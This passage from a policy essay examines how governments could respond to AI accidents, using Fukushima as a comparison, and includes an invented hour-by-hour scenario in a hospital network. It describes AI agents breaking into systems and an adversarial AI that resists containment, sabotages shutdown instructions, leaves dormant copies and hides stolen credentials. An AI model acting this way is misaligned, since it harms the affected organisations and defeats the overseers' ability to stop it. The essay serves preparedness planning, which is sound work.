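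The most likely source is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff have tested frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISSI and the NSA test models before release under a June 2026 executive order, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Developers take part voluntarily. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased, and in a similar accident the government's testers might never have seen the model.

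CISA would hear about some accidents from the victims. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain that civilian federal agencies must notify it of security incidents on their systems. If an agent attacked several departments at once, CISA might be the first to see the pattern. But Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was not part of the task force in early November, and that experts warned this could hamper work with critical infrastructure operators. The White House has since lifted hiring limits at CISA, which plans to add several hundred people.

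Prosecutors can seek a warrant for a company's records, and the Federal Trade Commission can compel a company to hand over documents. Neither method is likely to give the government someone who can explain the evidence the same evening.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body whose scientists test the latest models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. Ministers could also convene SAGE, the expert panel that advised on Fukushima. None of them has a legal right to inspect a developer's models.

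In an August statement on the summer's incidents, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse wrote that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". In October, according to Tech.eu, the government said that the NCSC and the institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that it might strengthen planned cybersecurity laws. Until that work is finished, a prime minister would rely on people who know the technology well but have no agreed plan for this kind of accident.

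#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It can require a developer to provide documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to examine the model. A scientific panel of outside specialists can also alert it to a danger. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could help national teams trace an attack, but it has no comparable power over developers.

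These powers suit an investigation lasting weeks better than an emergency lasting hours. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and a company can take time to answer a request for documents. Most of the largest developers are American, so the engineers and the logs may be in California when the Commission's president needs an answer. On the first evening she would probably have to ask the company for help. Australia's officials did this, and waited five days for a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.

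## How far Fukushima is a precedent for an AI accident

A leader who has to ask an AI developer for help on the first evening of an accident is in roughly the same position as Kan was when he sent for someone from TEPCO. AI governance researchers disagree about whether nuclear history is a useful guide to what should happen next.

### How researchers have used the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. They mostly cover the history of nuclear weapons, including early attempts to control them, the arms race, and the treaties and inspections that followed. A newer group of studies looks at how governments regulate dangerous industries at home, including nuclear power. Several recommend a single outside overseer with technical expertise, and the reporting of near misses as well as accidents.

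Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology say that AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium, that it changes faster than institutions can, and that private companies lead its development. The last objection is weaker when the comparison is with power stations rather than bombs, because a private company owned Fukushima Daiichi and knew more about the plant than the regulator did.

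Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can help even when the match is poor. It supplies concepts, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. This defence is fair, but it applies to almost any comparison, and a government preparing for an accident needs to know which lessons to act on.

Just Security uses nuclear accidents, including Fukushima, as a warning about public opinion. It cites an analysis that linked the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. Fear of a similar backlash gives AI developers a reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep quiet about small ones.

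### The case that Fukushima transfers

Much of what went wrong in Tokyo could happen with any complicated technology that a company runs and a government only supervises, and had little to do with physics. TEPCO misunderstood its own readings, NISA's officials could not explain the plant, and ministers who had stopped trusting their advisers telephoned the site themselves.

Some of what happened at Fukushima has already happened with AI. OpenAI did not at first recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and Services Australia treated the Medicare breach as an ordinary software flaw. Funabashi saw the same weaknesses in Japan's response to COVID-19, which also supports treating Fukushima as a precedent, because it suggests that the weaknesses are not specific to nuclear accidents.

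Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, goes further and proposes copying American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the AI system and require better safeguards. Ortega groups these industries because the worst accident in each could kill thousands of people within months.

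Similar death tolls are a good reason to take AI accidents as seriously as nuclear ones, but weaker evidence that the same rules would work. A 24-hour deadline helps little if the developer takes weeks to notice an accident. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

### The case that it transfers badly

The location of Fukushima Daiichi was known, so ministers could set an evacuation zone around it. Scientists had understood decay heat for decades, so even without readings, an expert could have told Kan that fuel would melt if it was not covered by water. The law listed the conditions for an emergency, and Yoshida sent his first notice about five minutes after the tsunami peaked.

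An adviser on AI has much less information to work with. Ortega notes that no current tool can reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. A model is also a set of files, so someone who steals it can run it elsewhere. Even the official version may run in many data centres with backup systems, so it can't be shut down from a single point, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

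Fukushima also does not prepare a government for an AI that resists containment, because a reactor does not resist the people trying to cool it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, agents might interact too fast for people to follow, and disconnecting them from each other would end the problem. Automatic circuit breakers, which Gruetzemacher compares to a reactor's emergency shutdown, suit this case. In an adversarial case, the AI works against the people containing it and might leave dormant copies that restart later.

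The reactor comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a successful shutdown may not end the danger. The emergency shutdown at Fukushima worked, but three cores still melted because the fuel kept producing heat. Stopping an AI agent could likewise leave behind passwords it had stolen and accounts it had hidden.

### The case for other models

Network defenders already deal with intruders who hide, copy their tools and come back. Gruetzemacher writes that existing plans for loss of control closely follow the usual steps of cyber incident response: prepare, detect, contain, remove the threat, recover and review. Responders can start from the victim's own records, which suits accidents that the victim is the first to notice.

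Aviation offers a model for what to do after an accident. In the United States, one agency investigates a crash and another changes the rules. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argues that voluntary safety schemes can use what companies know. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of the US government's readiness, drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning.

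*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on any single precedent. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. A government that prepares only for an AI version of Fukushima could likewise be unprepared for an accident that unfolds differently.

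These models have gaps too. Crash investigators arrive after the accident is over. Australia's cyber procedure gave a "low" rating to an event that worried the prime minister's office. Fukushima is more useful for the hours when an accident is still unfolding and a leader has to act on advice that may be wrong.

### Four tests

The differences between Fukushima and an AI accident matter most for speed of detection. TEPCO reported its emergency the same afternoon, while OpenAI took nearly 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. But prompt notice helped Kan less than one might expect, because TEPCO misunderstood what was happening at Unit 1. In an AI accident,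 the government could be warned late by a developer that also misunderstands what is happening.

Fukushima is a useful precedent in that both governments depended on the company involved for information. NISA relied on TEPCO for its figures, and Australia needed OpenAI to explain what it had asked the agent to do. But Australia also had its own logs, which OpenAI did not control. A government facing an AI accident may therefore have a better independent source in the victim's logs, provided that it contacts the victim early.

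**The advisers' knowledge.** AI experts have less settled theory to rely on than nuclear engineers had in 2011. In 2026 they could not agree on whether the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control. But the gap between the two fields is smaller than this suggests, because nuclear experts made mistakes despite well-understood physics. Madarame wrongly ruled out a hydrogen explosion, and Jaczko wrongly said the Unit 4 fuel pool had no water.

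Kaieda had a clear legal power to order venting, although a stuck valve could still prevent it. American officials have no equivalent power designed for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that had stalled by September, would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The developer would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, possible triggers include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

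In 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its Claude Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models. Anthropic could not separate those users from Americans, so it cut off everyone. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models, and it would not have stopped anyone from using a stolen copy.

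### Captured or only dependent

An AI regulator could also give a leader poor advice because it has grown too close to the companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that companies belong in the policy debate, but worry that the influence of American developers could lead to regulatory capture. The voluntary White House accord gives this worry some support, since the companies are hiring their own auditors. AI companies also want to shape the laws that politicians consider after a catastrophe, according to an Axios report relayed by NDTV.

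Other evidence suggests dependence on the developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they can keep working with them. It also reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over attacks by the company's agents. A state that sues a developer is not obviously under its control, but it may still need the developer's logs to understand an accident.

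The best sign of regulatory capture in Japan was that NISA did not act on some problems it knew about. This test is hard to apply to the American and British bodies that examine AI models, because they have few powers they could fail to use. It will be easier to apply to the EU's AI Office, which has stronger powers.

On the first night, a captured adviser and a dependent one might both repeat the developer's account. The difference matters more for reform, because data and skilled staff would help a dependent regulator, while a captured one could ignore better data. California's expert panel proposed licensing auditors and suggested that state officials might assign their work instead of letting developers hire them. Having officials assign the work would reduce the pressure Saurous described, though auditors would still need the developers' cooperation to do it well.

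### An invented accident, hour by hour

The accident below and its numbers are invented. A developer is testing 300 AI agents that repair software. Many hospitals use the public version of the agents' underlying model to write letters and book appointments. The prime minister can call on a cyber agency and an AI institute, but she has no legal power over the developer.

#### 18:00: a break-in at a hospital supplier

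A software supplier finds an intruder creating accounts at 11 hospitals faster than any person could type. Officials want to know more before they declare an emergency. Kan lost time this way by asking technical questions that could have waited until after he declared one.

The prime minister should ask, "What would we do now if this were an AI agent, and what would it cost to be wrong?"

Her adviser could answer, "It's about 80% likely to be an AI agent. I'm fairly confident because of the speed. We should call the developers and the AI institute. If we're wrong, we'll have interrupted some people's evenings, but if we wait until morning, it could reach many more hospitals."

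#### 20:00: the developer says the agents are not its own

TEPCO sincerely but wrongly told NISA that Unit 1 had cooling, and this developer may be just as sincere. The government therefore needs to ask what the developer has checked and what it hasn't. The developer has checked its public service but not its internal tests.

Before the call, the adviser thought there was a 50% chance that the agents belonged to this developer. If they do, there is perhaps a 60% chance that it would not know yet and would deny it. If they don't, it would certainly deny it. The chance that they are its own is now

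(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375, or about 38%.

"There's still more than a one in three chance that the agents are theirs," the adviser says. "My confidence is low, because I had to guess how well they know their own tests. Checking will take them two hours, and if they put it off until morning, the agents could have all night. Ask them to start now."

#### 23:00: what to switch off

The developer finds that the agents are its own and offers to stop them. One minister wants the developer to switch off the public version too. An adviser who says only that the risk of leaving it on is "not zero" would repeat Madarame's mistake over seawater.

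The prime minister asks, "What would each shutdown stop, and whom would it hurt?"

"Stop the test agents immediately," the adviser says. "There's perhaps a 10% chance that one has left a copy running somewhere else. I have low confidence in that estimate, and the chance could be 3% or 30%. Switching off the public version wouldn't stop that copy, and it would disrupt hospitals tonight. If we wait for a better estimate, all 300 agents will keep running."

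The prime minister's office sends the developer a short written request to stop the test agents. This avoids repeating another failure from 2011, when Takekuro treated an unfinished discussion as a reason to stop injecting seawater.

#### 02:00: whether to warn the hospitals

Investigators know that the agents got in through the supplier's update account, but they do not have a full list of the hospitals affected. Officials want to finish the list before warning anyone. In 2011 officials held back the SPEEDI forecasts because they had no estimate of how much radioactive material the plant was releasing, although the wind direction could have helped people decide which way to evacuate.

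"What do we know that a hospital could use tonight?" the prime minister asks.

The adviser replies, "We're 90% sure about the update account, and we have high confidence in that estimate because the supplier's logs match the developer's. Hospitals can close the account in minutes, and doing so means missing one night of updates. The full list won't be ready until noon, and waiting for it would leave them exposed for ten hours."

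Someone should also telephone any hospital that does not reply. In 2011 the town of Okuma assumed that buses had taken everyone from Futaba Hospital.

#### 08:00: a call from the chief executive

In an AI accident, the chief executive could tell a minister that the company is "taking everything offline", and the minister could think this means deleting the logs and sending the investigators home. Shimizu's call about leaving the plant caused a similar misunderstanding that lasted for hours.

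The prime minister has an official ask the engineer in charge, "What stays on, and who stays?"

The official says, "It's about 95% likely that they'll keep the logs and the 12 investigators. I'm very confident, because the engineer read me the plan. Getting it in writing will take ten minutes, and nothing else has to wait for it."

#### 17:00: whether to reconnect

In an AI accident, hospitals might ask for their updates to be restored when nobody has seen the agents for several hours. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat would bring back the original danger. The operators of Fukushima's Unit 3 took a similar risk when they shut down a working cooling system before its replacement was ready.

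The question now is, "If a copy were still running, would we have seen it?" The adviser thinks there was a 70% chance of seeing it by now. The earlier estimate of 10% becomes

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

"It's probably gone," the adviser says. "I'd put the chance of a copy at 3%, with moderate confidence, because the 10% was partly a guess. I'd reconnect five hospitals tonight and the rest tomorrow if nothing happens. Keeping them all disconnected for another day would delay about 2,000 test results."

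These percentages are only judgments, and a minister could take them too literally. But people can usefully dispute a percentage, which they can't do with "not zero". For example, an engineer who thinks the chance of a surviving copy is 40% can object to an estimate of 10%.

### What a government could prepare

The easiest preparation is to have a named liaison at each developer. TEPCO arranged something similar overnight in 2011. A liaison might know as little as Takekuro did, or might have to clear every answer with the company's lawyers, so the government should ask for an engineer who can see the logs of internal tests, with a deputy to cover when that engineer is asleep.

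A shared data link would let officials check what the liaison tells them, but it would also attract spies and could expose customers' private information. Both sides could keep the link closed until an incident and test it regularly. Even then, officials would need people who understood the data and asked questions about it, which NISA's inspectors at the plant did not do.

Governments could also choose outside experts in advance, with security clearances and contracts ready. They should decide whom each expert will advise, because nobody did this for Kosako's team. But many of the best people work for the developers or want to work with them. A government can ask experts to declare these ties and can choose some from universities, though university experts may know less about the newest models.

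Exercises would show whether any of this worked. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold them, and OpenAI told Axios that it already works through different scenarios. Governments could ask to take part in developers' exercises. But practice can narrow people's thinking, and Japan's drills had left out severe accidents and combined disasters.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood. They use three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios for each kind of threat, or 32 for four kinds. Their pilot rated only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list, each at most twice, so its results are tentative. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, and if that holds up, a government could fail because it lacked just one of them.

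Emergency powers are the most controversial preparation. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include a power to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. The state legislature would have to approve all of this first.

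Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that such powers would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the federal bill probably could not stop an intrusion immediately and that companies might only meet its minimum standard. A shutdown could also harm people who depend on the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight.

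The Cato Institute worries more about the abuse of emergency powers. Many state emergency laws apply to any "man-made" disaster and let a governor suspend regulations or take private property. Cato wants emergency declarations to require an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the developer, and to lapse unless the legislature approves them within a short period, such as 14 days. It also wants a list of the powers that officials may use in an AI emergency.

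These limits are sensible, but an independent finding could take weeks, as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack did. A law could let officials order a three-day shutdown on the evidence they have and require an independent finding to extend it. Officials could still misuse this power, but in the export-control case the government had no power designed for AI, so it used a broader one.
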